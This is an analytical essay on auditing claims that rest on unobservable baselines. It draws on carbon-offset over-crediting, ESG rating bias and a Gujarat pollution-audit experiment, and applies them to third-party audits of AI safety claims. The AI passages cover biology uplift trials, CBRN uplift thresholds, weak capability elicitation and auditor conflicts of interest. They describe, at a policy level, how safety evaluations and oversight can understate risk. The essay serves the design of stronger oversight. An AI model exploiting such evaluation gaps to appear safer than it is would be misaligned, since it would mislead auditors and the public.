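Probst and colleagues' total may understate the real cuts, because they counted "no significant cut" as zero and a study can miss a small effect. But most of the underlying studies ignored some sources of error, such as leakage, that would have made the results worse. Romm and colleagues put over-crediting in the most widely used programmes at a factor of five to ten or more in many cases. Their review isn't independent confirmation, because it draws on Probst's study, which in turn draws on work by West, one of Probst's co-authors. The evidence that most of these credits were bad is strong, but it comes from fewer separate investigations than there are papers.

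### Following the method and being right

A verifier who approves a bad baseline may have done what the registry asked. When Giles and Coglianese published a paper on who had audited 95 overstated projects, Verra replied that the auditor's job is to determine whether a project followed the rules, and that the rules are there to manage the uncertainty.

In the invented forest, the verifier would check that the 2% came from an approved calculation, that the reference area met the criteria and that the arithmetic was right. A forecast can pass all of these checks and still be four times too high. A buyer will then take the verifier's report as a statement about carbon, although it is accurate only about the procedure.

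West and colleagues suggest three ways in which approved methods could produce forecasts of forest loss that were too high. Project developers may have extrapolated from a period of high loss that didn't last. The rules tended to fix a baseline for ten years, even if conditions changed. Or someone may have inflated the baseline on purpose to sell more credits. In Brazil, even an honest project could get its baseline wrong. Forest loss there was high before 2004, and then government policy reduced it sharply. Baselines from the earlier years gave projects credit for that reduction.

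Even a baseline that is right on average can fail, because project developers choose whether to take part. Many American forest projects use the regional average carbon per hectare for their type of forest as the baseline. An owner whose land already holds more than the average can collect credits for the difference without changing anything. These owners have the most reason to sign up, a problem economists call adverse selection. Probst and colleagues cite a study of 90 such projects, which found that owners had already been logging the enrolled land less than average for decades. Some chemical plants also raised the baseline themselves. Plants in Russia that earned credits for destroying waste gas abruptly began to produce more of it.

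### How small judgments add up

The forest project failed because of one bad number, but cookstove projects show that several slightly generous numbers can do as much damage. These projects earn credits because efficient stoves burn less wood and so release less carbon dioxide. In *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024) recalculated the credits of 51 projects in 25 countries. They estimated that the projects should have received about 2.9 million credits instead of 26.7 million, which is over-crediting by a factor of 9.2 (plausible range 7.0 to 11.5).

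No single factor comes close to explaining this:

| Factor | What the projects reported | What independent research suggests | Over-crediting from this factor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households that use the new stove at all | 86% | 58% | 1.4 times |
| Meals those households cook on it | 98% | 52% | 1.4 times |
| Meals they still cook on the old stove | 2% | 68% | 1.1 times |
| Share of firewood that would not grow back | on average 3 times the published estimate | the published estimate | 1.7 times |

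Fuel consumption and the conversion of charcoal into firewood contributed factors of 1.4 and 1.5, respectively. The factor for emissions per unit of fuel was 0.6, which disadvantaged the project developers.

Any of these choices might look acceptable to a verifier. But if six judgments are each 1.4 times too generous and their effects multiply, the result is about 7.5 times too generous (1.4⁶). The numbers above don't simply multiply to 9.2 because the real factors interact in more complicated ways. The methods also let project developers choose among several sources for many of the inputs. Better figures for the firewood had been public for eight years, but every project in the sample used higher ones.

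The way the projects collected data made the over-crediting worse. One approved method asked households whether they had used the new stove in the last week or month. If they said yes, the project could count the stove as in full use for the next year or two, with a discount if they said they also used the old one. The interviewers worked for the project developer, and people tend to give the answers they think an interviewer wants. Projects using a newer method, which meters fuel or uses sales records, were over-credited only 1.5 times, though the sample contained just three of them. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues replaced survey answers with averages from other research, so their result is much more reliable for the whole group than for any one project.

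Anthropic's staff survey about Claude involved a similar series of small judgments. No single one looks decisive, so an auditor should list them all and work out what would happen to the conclusion if they were all biased in the same direction.

### What defenders say about newer methods

Verra's main reply is that critics judge its current program by old rules. It has replaced its forest and cookstove methods, and the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, a standards body, has approved the new ones. Verra is right that its rules have changed, but when it replied, no project using the new forest method had completed registration, so nobody could yet check whether it produced better credits.

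Many researchers, including West and colleagues, favor dynamic baselines. Each year, the project compares its forest loss with that of similar unprotected land, instead of relying on a ten-year forecast. In the invented example, a dynamic baseline would have been 0.5% instead of 2%. If a government policy or a fall in beef prices slows clearing everywhere, the baseline falls too.

West and colleagues also list problems with using control areas. Some forests have no good match, a project developer could damage the control area to make the project look better, and suitable control land may run out after some years. Alternatively, a government agency could set one baseline for a whole region. This takes the decision away from the people who profit from it, but the baseline may be slower to reflect events. Both approaches estimate an outcome that no one can observe. Romm and colleagues quote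 an older verdict that no test of additionality "can provide certainty about what would have happened otherwise".

### The control group in an AI trial

When people worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, they usually talk about "uplift", meaning how much better people do with a model than without it:

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

AI researchers have a big advantage over forestry researchers in estimating the second term, the baseline, because they can randomly assign who gets the model. The results of the people who don't get it show roughly how the others would have done without the model. Only 9 of the 65 studies that Probst and colleagues reviewed used random assignment.

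*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In it, 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, with all AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Assessors judged the samples without knowing which group they came from.

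Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial can't show that AI models add no danger, though an AI company could cite it as proof. So few people finished that the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on other measures. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, which the team added afterwards, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

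Statistical tests guard against announcing an effect that isn't there. This protects patients when the test is of a new medicine, but it protects the company when the test is of a dangerous capability, because a small or unlucky trial will find "no significant difference" whatever the truth is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter p-value threshold for new findings, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. That makes sense for a claim that AI helps students, but a company claiming safety should have to show that any uplift is small enough. It should state the largest uplift it considers tolerable, and the auditor should check whether the top of the range lies below that limit. If the limit were a doubling, the trial with 153 novices would not be enough to pass.

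A second trial shows how much the result depends on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, and tested models from roughly the same period, but its participants answered questions and solved problems on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. The exact figure deserves some caution because there were only 57 participants, who all knew which group they were in, but the contrast with the first trial is striking. Perhaps AI had become very good at telling novices what to do while helping much less with the manual skill of doing it. A company that tested only one of these would get a very different answer depending on which it chose.

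### How the choice of baseline and threshold decides the result

Both trials compared AI with an internet without AI. By December 2026, few people still use such an internet. Someone who can't get a particular new model will use another one, so a company can reasonably argue that the baseline should include its rivals' models.

Suppose 5% of people succeed at some dangerous task with the internet alone, 8% with last year's best model and 11% with a new one. The new model adds 3 percentage points compared with last year's model and 6 compared with the internet alone. If every company measures against its competitors' latest models, each release adds a little and nobody reports the total. An auditor should ask for both figures, because the smaller one helps in deciding whether to release one more model, and a government needs the larger one to know how far AI has raised the danger.

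The threshold for counting an effect matters as much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Amazon recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a search engine and others used an unreleased Amazon model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. To count as "material uplift", the improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. Only the radiological plans met this standard. But the study also tested whether at least 10% of the plans showed expert-level instruction from the model, and all four domains exceeded that limit, with between 19% and 69%.

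A summary of that study could truthfully report a problem in one domain or in four. Gupta and colleagues recommend fixing the criteria before collecting any data. This at least stops a company from choosing the more favorable result afterwards, but it doesn't show that the criteria are good. The more conditions a result must meet to count as uplift, the easier it is for a model to pass. In response to the radiological result, Amazon added safeguards and tested again before wider release.

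### When testers fail to make a model do something

AI companies also claim that a model can't do something, such as break into a well-defended network. One success by testers disproves the claim, but a failure shows only that those testers couldn't do it with the tools and time they had. Whether the claim is true depends on what better testers would have achieved, which nobody observed either.

People can get much less out of a model than it is capable of. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the models often scored higher alone than novices did when working with them. Of the laboratory novices who had AI, 40% never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong. More effort alone may not help, since those who used the models most did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year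 old.

An auditor who receives such a claim should ask who the testers were, how long they had, which safeguards were off, and whether they were still making progress when they stopped. If the best attempt on the last day was much better than the best attempt a week earlier, the testing ended before it reached the limit of the model's ability.

### What an auditor should do with a claim that rests on a baseline

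It helps to sort a company's claims before testing any of them.

| Claim | What the auditor can observe | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A named committee approved the release | The minutes | Nothing |
| The model refused 990 of these 1,000 requests | The same test, run again | Nothing, as long as the claim stops there |
| The model adds little danger | How people do with it | How they would do without it |
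| The model can't carry out this attack | That the testers failed | What better testers or more time would have achieved |
| The safeguard prevented misuse | The requests it blocked | What those users would have done otherwise |
| AI has doubled the speed of our research | The research the company finished | How much it would have finished without AI |

The auditor can and should settle the first two. The risk is that someone later overstates them, for example by reporting 990 refusals out of 1,000 as "the model is safe from misuse".

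For the others, the auditor should first get the company to write down which people, with which tools and how much time, it is using as the comparison, because "adds little danger" has no meaning without one. The auditor should then estimate the baseline independently, preferably before seeing the company's figure, which could influence the estimate. It is also worth checking that the company followed its own method, but the auditor should report that as a separate finding.

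The auditor should report the result as a range and find its ends by varying all the doubtful judgments together. In the cookstove case, varying them one at a time would have made each factor look harmless. A wide range is often still enough to judge a claim, as it was for the forest project's claim of 80,000 credits. If the claim holds at one end of the range and fails at the other, the auditor should report that the evidence doesn't settle it.

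Where the auditor or the company runs a new test, someone should publicly register the plan beforehand, including the main outcome, the number of participants, the exact model and the result that would count as failure. Plans may still change. Hong and colleagues lowered the bar for producing virus to a fifth of its original level after the study had ended, but before they knew who had been in which group. Because they disclosed the change and its timing, readers can judge it. A small pilot is also worth the money, because the main trial won't show much if almost everyone fails or almost everyone succeeds without the model. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot that was too small for a significant result, but they found it useful to watch how people worked with the AI.

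Nobody can run an eight-week trial for every model when companies release new ones every few months, but auditors can share part of the work. People's performance without AI doesn't change much from one month to the next, so a government institute could run the control groups, publish the results and let several auditors use them, much as one regional baseline can serve all the forest projects in an area. The institute would have to rerun the control groups regularly, and auditors would have to use the same tasks and similar participants, or the comparison would not be valid. When that is still too slow, the auditor can state that the risk is very low if the company's estimate of what people can do without the model is right, and that nobody outside the company has checked that estimate.

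## How payment and business ties bias the checker

A verifier had to approve every generous guess that inflated the cookstove credits, and the project developer chose and paid that verifier. Under this arrangement, called auditee-pays, a checker may approve a doubtful claim for fear of losing the client, or it may come to see the evidence as the client does and approve the claim in good faith. The difference matters for audit design because heavier penalties for bad work should deter an auditor who knows a claim is doubtful but may do little about one who believes it.

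### When leniency pays

Suppose an auditor has found that a client's safety claim is false. Future work for this client is worth $1 million in profit. The client has a 95% chance of renewing the contract after a clean report and a 50% chance after an adverse one, so an adverse report costs the auditor 0.45 × $1 million = $450,000 on average. If the auditor writes a clean report, there is a 3% chance that someone will expose it, which would cost the auditor $5 million in damages and lost business, or $150,000 on average. The auditor therefore makes $300,000 more on average by writing the clean report.

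Leniency pays as long as

chance of exposure < (fall in chance of renewal × value of client) ÷ cost of exposure

With these numbers, the limit is $450,000 ÷ $5 million = 9%. The figures are invented, but it is useful to see how the limit moves when one of them changes:

| What changes | Cost of an honest adverse report | Cost of exposure | Leniency pays until exposure is likelier than |
|---|---|---|---|
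| Nothing | $450,000 | $5 million | 9% |
| Exposure comes ten years later (discounted at 8% a year) | $450,000 | $2.3 million in today's money | 19% |
| Five other clients of the same value hear of the adverse report, and each is 10 points less likely to renew | $950,000 | $5 million | 19% |
| The auditor also sells this client consulting worth $2 million in profit, and would lose both contracts together | $1.35 million | $5 million | 27% |
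| The client can't easily leave, and renews 85% of the time even after an adverse report | $100,000 | $5 million | 2% |

At a 3% chance of exposure, honesty pays only in the last row.

Carbon verifiers have worked under conditions much like those in the middle rows. Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told the climate news outlet Drilled that nobody would hire a verifier again after it had rejected 80% of a project's credits. Verifiers that approve bad credits are found out late and seem to face few consequences. The four verifiers that approved credits at Kariba were all still auditing in 2025, Giles said in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*.

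In an AI audit, a mistake about everyday reliability will soon come out, but a mistaken finding of "very low risk of catastrophe" may go uncontradicted for years. Auditors therefore have the strongest financial incentive to be lenient about catastrophic risk, where accuracy matters most.

The calculation leaves out the auditor's conscience and the possibility that a client wants a strict auditor. A company with good safeguards can benefit from an auditor whose approval is hard to get, but only if customers and governments can tell strict auditors from lenient ones. That is difficult when they can't see the evidence.

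It also assumes that the auditor knows the claim is false, which real auditors rarely do. If this auditor thought the claim had an even chance of being true, the average cost of a clean report would fall to $75,000, because half the time there would be nothing to expose. That cost therefore depends heavily on how the auditor reads the evidence.

### Bias that the checker doesn't notice

*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, by Max Bazerman and his co-authors in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that accountants can't be fully impartial about a company that hires, pays and can fire them. It attributes this to unconscious bias rather than corruption, saying that people with a stake in a conclusion judge the evidence for it too favorably.

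*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which participants' judgments moved towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their public reports matched their private judgments, so they apparently believed their biased assessments and were not just misreporting to please a client.

Auditors can be biased even when no money is at stake. Giles described an experiment in which researchers told auditors to imagine that they represented the seller in a made-up deal, and the auditors leaned towards the seller. In another experiment, researchers tried to reduce bias by making financial auditors explain their reasoning to a small board, but the bias got worse. Giles gave no figures for either experiment, so it is hard to know how much weight to give them. Still, the second is a reason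 to be wary of review panels that only listen to the auditor's explanation, and to prefer panels where a member examines the evidence separately.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Bazerman and his co-authors identified several conditions that make this bias worse. AI audits meet at least four of them:

- The standards are flexible or ambiguous, as they still are in AI auditing.
- The auditor knows the people whom an adverse report would hurt, but not those whom a false clean report would hurt. METR's reviewers shared a Slack channel with Anthropic's staff. The possible victims of an unsafe model are strangers, and perhaps a statistic.
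- An adverse report has immediate consequences for the auditor, such as a lost contract.
- The relationship is long. There are so few AI companies that an auditor who specialises in them will deal with the same people year after year.

Carbon verifiers also have plenty of room for bias. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles reported counting more than 100 verifier judgments in a single audit. If 100 judgments were each 1% too generous and the errors multiplied as the cookstove factors did, the total would be 2.7 times the correct figure.

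Fear and sincere bias also reinforce each other. An auditor who worries about losing a contract has a reason to hope the client's claim is true, and becoming more convinced of it eases the worry.

### Who approved 95 overstated projects

Giles and Coglianese (2025), in *Flawed third-party audits undermine the credibility of carbon offset markets*, tested whether a few bad firms are to blame for audit failures, as defenders of an audit system can claim after a scandal. They looked up who had checked 95 projects on Verra's registry that protected forests, changed how farmers grow rice or distributed cookstoves. All had claimed far too many credits, according to Verra or peer-reviewed research.

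Verifiers had carried out 305 audits of these 95 projects and approved all of the projects. Of the 33 verifiers on Verra's list at the end of 2024, 21, or about two-thirds, had done at least one of the audits. Mongabay at first reported that two-thirds of the verifiers who worked on the projects had failed to spot the flaws, and later corrected it. The two-thirds is a share of all the verifiers on the list, including those who never worked on any of the 95.

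Verra objected that the researchers had picked 95 projects, out of 2,485, that they already knew to be bad. Giles and Coglianese answered, in replies reprinted in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, that they had never presented the sample as typical. They wanted to know whether a handful of verifiers had approved the worst projects or a large number had, and the sample is reasonable for that question. It can't be used to estimate how often verifiers get things wrong. Neither can Verra's figure, that the 95 make up less than 4% of its projects, because researchers haven't examined most of the others.

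A more serious weakness seems to be that a firm that does many audits can easily have "at least one" bad one. A verifier with a 95% chance of getting each audit right would still have a 92% chance of at least one bad audit in 50 (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), so the 21 could include some quite careful firms. Verra's initial review also found that only four verifiers were responsible for most of the validations with problems. Giles and Coglianese didn't address this in their reply, though it can be true that many verifiers had bad audits and that a few were responsible for most of them.

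Verra treats this concentration as evidence that the system as a whole is sound. But if project developers can choose their verifier, some will pick whoever they expect to be lenient (auditor shopping), and the most lenient firms will then do most of the bad audits. We would expect concentration whether or not developers seek out the bad firms. To find out whether they do, researchers would need every verifier's full record, including the projects it refused and which verifiers those developers went to next. Transparency International U.S. wants the market to publish failed verifications and repeat relationships between verifiers and clients, which would supply much of this information.

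Verra also objects that it is unfair to blame verifiers for a client's crime, since some of the cookstove projects belonged to C-Quest Capital, whose former chief executive faces criminal charges over alleged fraud. Giles and Coglianese reply that the reason for the over-crediting doesn't matter, because verifiers signed off anyway. That is a fair answer to anyone who tells buyers that verifiers guarantee a credit, but it is less convincing as evidence of bias, because an impartial verifier can miss a good forgery. Finally, Verra cites its suspension of four verifiers involved in 37 rice projects as proof that its oversight works. The suspensions show that verifiers can be punished for bad work, but they came only after the verifiers had approved the projects.

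The International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, the verifiers' trade body, agrees with Verra that a verifier's job is to check compliance with the rules. It adds that the registry is responsible for the quality of the credits. Giles and Coglianese point out that the market's promoters, including Verra, have told buyers that auditors ensure a project's climate benefits are real. For an AI audit, the contract and the published summary should both state whether the auditor vouches for the company's safety or only for its compliance with its own policy.

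The study can't show that payment caused the bad audits, because all 305 audits took place under the same arrangement and there is nothing to compare them with. Evidence of cause has to come from the laboratory experiments and from places where the arrangement changed. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, pollution auditors reported much higher emissions once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

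Better payment rules alone would not have fixed the market either, because the methods were often flawed, as Benedict Probst told Mongabay. But some approvals are hard to blame on the method. Giles and Coglianese describe a verifier who saw unattended fires throughout a forest project and still agreed to rate its fire risk as zero.

### Buyers who are happy with a bad credit

Buyers who lose money on false claims usually push for better checks. Trishant Dev, of the Centre for Science and Environment in New Delhi, said in Drilled that a customer would protest if a shopkeeper sold two kilos of potatoes as five, but that everyone who trades in carbon benefits from an inflated claim. Project developers sell more credits, registries collect more fees, and buyers get more credits for their money.

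Buyers' use of the credits supports Dev's point, at least for some buyers. Kim, Li and Wu (2025), in *Carbon Offsets*, used the records of four registries to identify which listed companies had used credits and from which projects. Of the credits these companies used, 70% cost less than $4 a tonne. Cutting a tonne of their own emissions cost on average forty times as much as a credit.

To find out why companies buy carbon offsets, Kim, Li and Wu studied what happened after the rater Sustainalytics changed its method at the end of 2018. The change moved companies up or down by an average of 20 percentiles within their industries, so some looked worse without having done anything differently. Among companies whose boards had no ESG oversight, those that were downgraded then offset an extra 16% to 18% of their 2018 direct emissions, compared with companies that weren't downgraded. They were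 no more likely than before to choose high-quality credits.

Buying cheap, low-quality offsets seems to have worked for downgraded companies. Their ESG ratings and share of institutional investors recovered, much as they did for companies that had cut their own emissions. Sustainalytics confirmed to the researchers that it doesn't scrutinise companies' offset claims beyond what they disclose publicly. A verifier could therefore approve a weak credit, and an ESG rater could then give the company that bought it a better score without checking the credit.

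Heavy emitters in closely watched industries such as fossil fuels were an exception. After a downgrade, they didn't buy more offsets, but they became more likely to choose good ones and to cut their own emissions. This suggests that buyers care about quality when someone else is likely to check, and that buyers shouldn't be the only check.

The same doubt applies to AI audits. A business that needs an audit report to satisfy its own legal department may accept any report that reaches the conclusion it wants. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has more reason to read the report closely.

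### Raters who don't depend on the companies they rate

Three studies found signs of bias in ESG raters that sell to investors, each from a different source of income or influence. ESG ratings should suffer less from these problems because most raters sell to investors, who have no obvious reason to want a particular company rated too favorably. *Who should pay for ESG ratings?* (Lovo and Olivier, 2025) cites a 2022 survey by the European Securities and Markets Authority, which found that two-thirds of ESG raters are investor-pays and a third are issuer-pays.

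Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, studied what happened when credit-rating agencies bought ESG raters. In 2019 Moody's acquired a majority of Vigeo Eiris, and S&P acquired the ESG rating business of RobecoSAM. Companies pay Moody's and S&P for credit ratings, so after the acquisitions a company that bought its credit rating from Moody's was also an indirect client of Vigeo Eiris, although it paid Vigeo Eiris nothing.

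The researchers compared ratings in two steps:

1. They measured how far the acquired rater's score for each company differed from the consensus of three other raters (Refinitiv, MSCI and Sustainalytics). If a company really improves, all the raters should notice, so this relative rating removes most real changes in conduct.
2. They compared how the relative rating changed after the purchase for companies that were already credit-rating clients and for companies that weren't. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a new scoring method, cancels out.

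Clients' ratings rose by 0.134 more than those of non-clients, about 17% of a standard deviation of the relative rating. If relative ratings follow a bell curve, that would move a company from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Nobody could detect a bias of this size in a single rating, and Li and colleagues could detect it only because they had more than 25,000 ratings.

Other results make bias a more likely explanation than coincidence. According to Mirova's *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, an asset manager's summary of the study, the two groups had not meaningfully diverged before the purchases. The rise was 0.214 for the third of clients with the closest credit-rating ties and 0.108 for the third with the loosest. It was smaller for companies that disclosed more about themselves, where an inflated score would be easier to spot.

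The new ratings became worse at predicting ESG news about the clients of Moody's and S&P. They should have become better if the agencies had simply known their clients well and passed on useful information. The bias was also profitable, because clients with higher ESG ratings issued more green bonds and were more likely to have the same agency rate their new bonds.

Li and colleagues couldn't observe what happened inside the agencies. This pattern could have come from management instructions or from a new culture in which analysts give important clients the benefit of the doubt. The researchers also had to use other raters as their benchmark, and those raters have their own biases.

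A rater's owners can influence its ratings even when there is no client. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) studied companies that shared a large shareholder with the ESG rater KLD. After a change in KLD's ownership gave a company such a link, KLD raised the company's rating, while other raters left theirs unchanged. The effect was stronger when the shared owner held more of KLD. A fund that owns shares in both has a motive to seek higher ratings, because better ratings for the companies in its portfolio attract investors and increase its fees.

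Shared owners may also pass information to the rater. Tang and colleagues found some evidence of this, but the information was mostly favourable and unimportant. Companies with a shared owner and a high initial rating also did worse on ESG later, which doesn't suggest that KLD had learned something important about them. Tang and colleagues don't consider the cause settled, and they studied only one rater over a fairly short period.

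The third source of income is licensing indices. A rater that builds a share index from its own scores licenses it to investment funds, and the fee usually grows with the amount of money in the fund. Suhas Sridharan, one of the researchers, explained to Emory Business that if a fund grows from $1 billion to $3 billion, the fee may triple. The rater has a reason to want companies with rising share prices in the index, and those companies need good ESG scores to get in.

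Agrawal, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ESG ratings of ESG index providers*, compared MSCI, which earns a lot from indices, with Refinitiv, which mainly sells data. They used more than 7,500 ratings of about 1,500 American companies from 2012 to 2019. Companies with better share returns got higher ratings from MSCI than from Refinitiv. According to Mirova's summary, *ESG Ratings of ESG Index Providers*, MSCI's ratings rose when companies entered an ESG index and fell when they left, while Refinitiv's hardly moved. The higher ratings weren't followed by fewer violations or better diversity figures. Because the study compared only two raters, some unknown difference between them could explain these results. The finding also complicates the study of Moody's and S&P, since MSCI was one of the three raters in that study's benchmark.

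Business ties don't always make ratings worse. *Navigating New Waters* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the accounting firm Deloitte when it began to sell ESG ratings in China. The study found no evidence that Deloitte inflated the ratings of companies whose accounts it audited. Its ratings of those companies predicted bad ESG news better than its ratings of other companies or its competitors' ratings did. Perhaps Deloitte learned more from auditing accounts than a credit-rating agency learns from an ordinary client relationship, or perhaps an accounting firm has more to lose from a scandal. A business tie can bring knowledge as well as pressure, and nobody can tell in advance which will matter more.

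### What an AI auditor could stand to lose

Nobody will be able to repeat these studies with AI audits. To detect a bias as small as the one at Moody's and S&P reliably, a simple comparison would need more than 500 audits by auditors with a business tie and as many by auditors without one. The absence of proven bias among AI auditors therefore tells us very little, and whoever commissions an audit has to judge the risk from the auditor's finances. These are the dependencies to look for:

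- Fees. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, for example. The size of the fee matters less than its share of someone's income. A large firm might hardly notice the loss of one AI company, but the partner who runs that account would.

- Free computing credits. AI companies can let an auditor use their models for nothing, as Anthropic did with METR. Suppose a nonprofit with a budget of $10 million receives $2 million worth of free use. It can truthfully say that it accepts no payment, and it still depends on the company for a sixth of its resources.

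- Continued access. An auditor who loses free credits can buy computing elsewhere, but only the AI company can provide an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards switched off. For an organisation that exists to test such models, losing access may be worse than losing a fee. METR's review of Opus 4.6 shows that an auditor in this position can still be critical, though we don't know whether it would have been harsher with guaranteed access.

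- Consulting. A firm that helps a company write its safety policy and then audits the policy is judging its own work, and it may risk two contracts with one adverse report. It may also earn money by helping other businesses install the company's models. An adverse report could then cost it sales to customers who have nothing to do with the audit, much as a low ESG score could cost MSCI index fees.

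- Shared investors. A fund may own part of both the auditor and the AI company. For a nonprofit auditor, the equivalent is a major donor who holds shares in an AI company. Neither has to say anything for the auditor's staff to know what would please them.

An auditor can have several of these ties at once, and the company that hires it may be considering only one when it calls the auditor independent. The auditor should therefore disclose them together, including those of its parent company and its largest owners or donors. It should put a value on free services and give the total as a share of its income. Access has no market price, so the auditor should instead state what work it would have to stop if the company withdrew access, and whether the company can do that without giving a reason.

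## Who should choose and pay the auditor

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Economists changed the arrangement for some factories but not others, allowing a comparison that is missing for carbon verifiers.

### The safeguards Gujarat already had

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney emissions, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

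*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit scheme with strict written rules. Each audit team needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. An AI audit scheme with certification, rotation and penalties would have much the same rules.

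But the plants still chose and paid the auditors. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

### What the experiment changed

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 with the regulator's help and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, picked at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

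- Random assignment: the researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- A flat fee: the auditor received 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, whatever it reported.
- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
- Accuracy pay, in the second year only: the half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

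Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the engineering colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

### What the back-checks found

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates (dust and soot), and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. A reading in that range avoided attention from the regulator without looking suspiciously good. Auditors also reported ordinary readings for some very clean plants, probably because inventing a reading was cheaper than taking one.

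| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new system. Readings still clustered just below the limit, which shows that some false reports continued.

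Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the change wasn't caused by better auditors. This also suggests that the auditors had known how to measure pollution properly all along. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that incentives can stop auditors from inventing results, but weaker evidence about auditors who sincerely interpret what they find in a client's favour, as AI auditors might.

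Plants under the new system then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary) lower than at plants under the old system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the economists' research network, reports this as a 28% fall. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few plants under the old system had extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they believe the extreme readings were genuine.

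The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the pollution cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. An honest AI audit will probably change a company's behaviour only if somebody is similarly willing to act on it.

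More inspections alone seem to have achieved less. In a parallel experiment, the team roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four a year per plant. The regulator cited more violations, but *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report to its funder, found no significant fall in pollution in a preliminary analysis.

### Why the parts may not work separately

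Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as one package, so nobody can say how much of the 80% came from random assignment and how much from the rest. They had too few plants to test each part by itself, and they also expected some parts to fail alone:

- With higher fees but no back-checks, an auditor could pocket the extra money and keep inventing readings.
- With back-checks but no assignment, plants would still look for lenient auditors.
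- With assignment but too low a fee, the auditor couldn't afford to do the work.

Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But the researchers introduced it at all the plants under the new system at once, so something else that changed then could explain the jump.

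Back-checks worked well in Gujarat because a second team could visit the same pipe ten days later and measure the same thing. A second AI auditor can rerun a test of harmful requests if the company has kept the exact version of the model, but it can't remeasure a "very low" risk of catastrophe. A bonus for accuracy could therefore cover only the repeatable findings, which would give auditors a reason to spend less effort on the others.

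### Whether the reform lasted

The regulator's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but the High Court also had to agree, and random assignment and fixed fees began only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so that neither they nor officials can influence who audits which plant. According to Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020), the regulator planned to use the software again for 2020–21.

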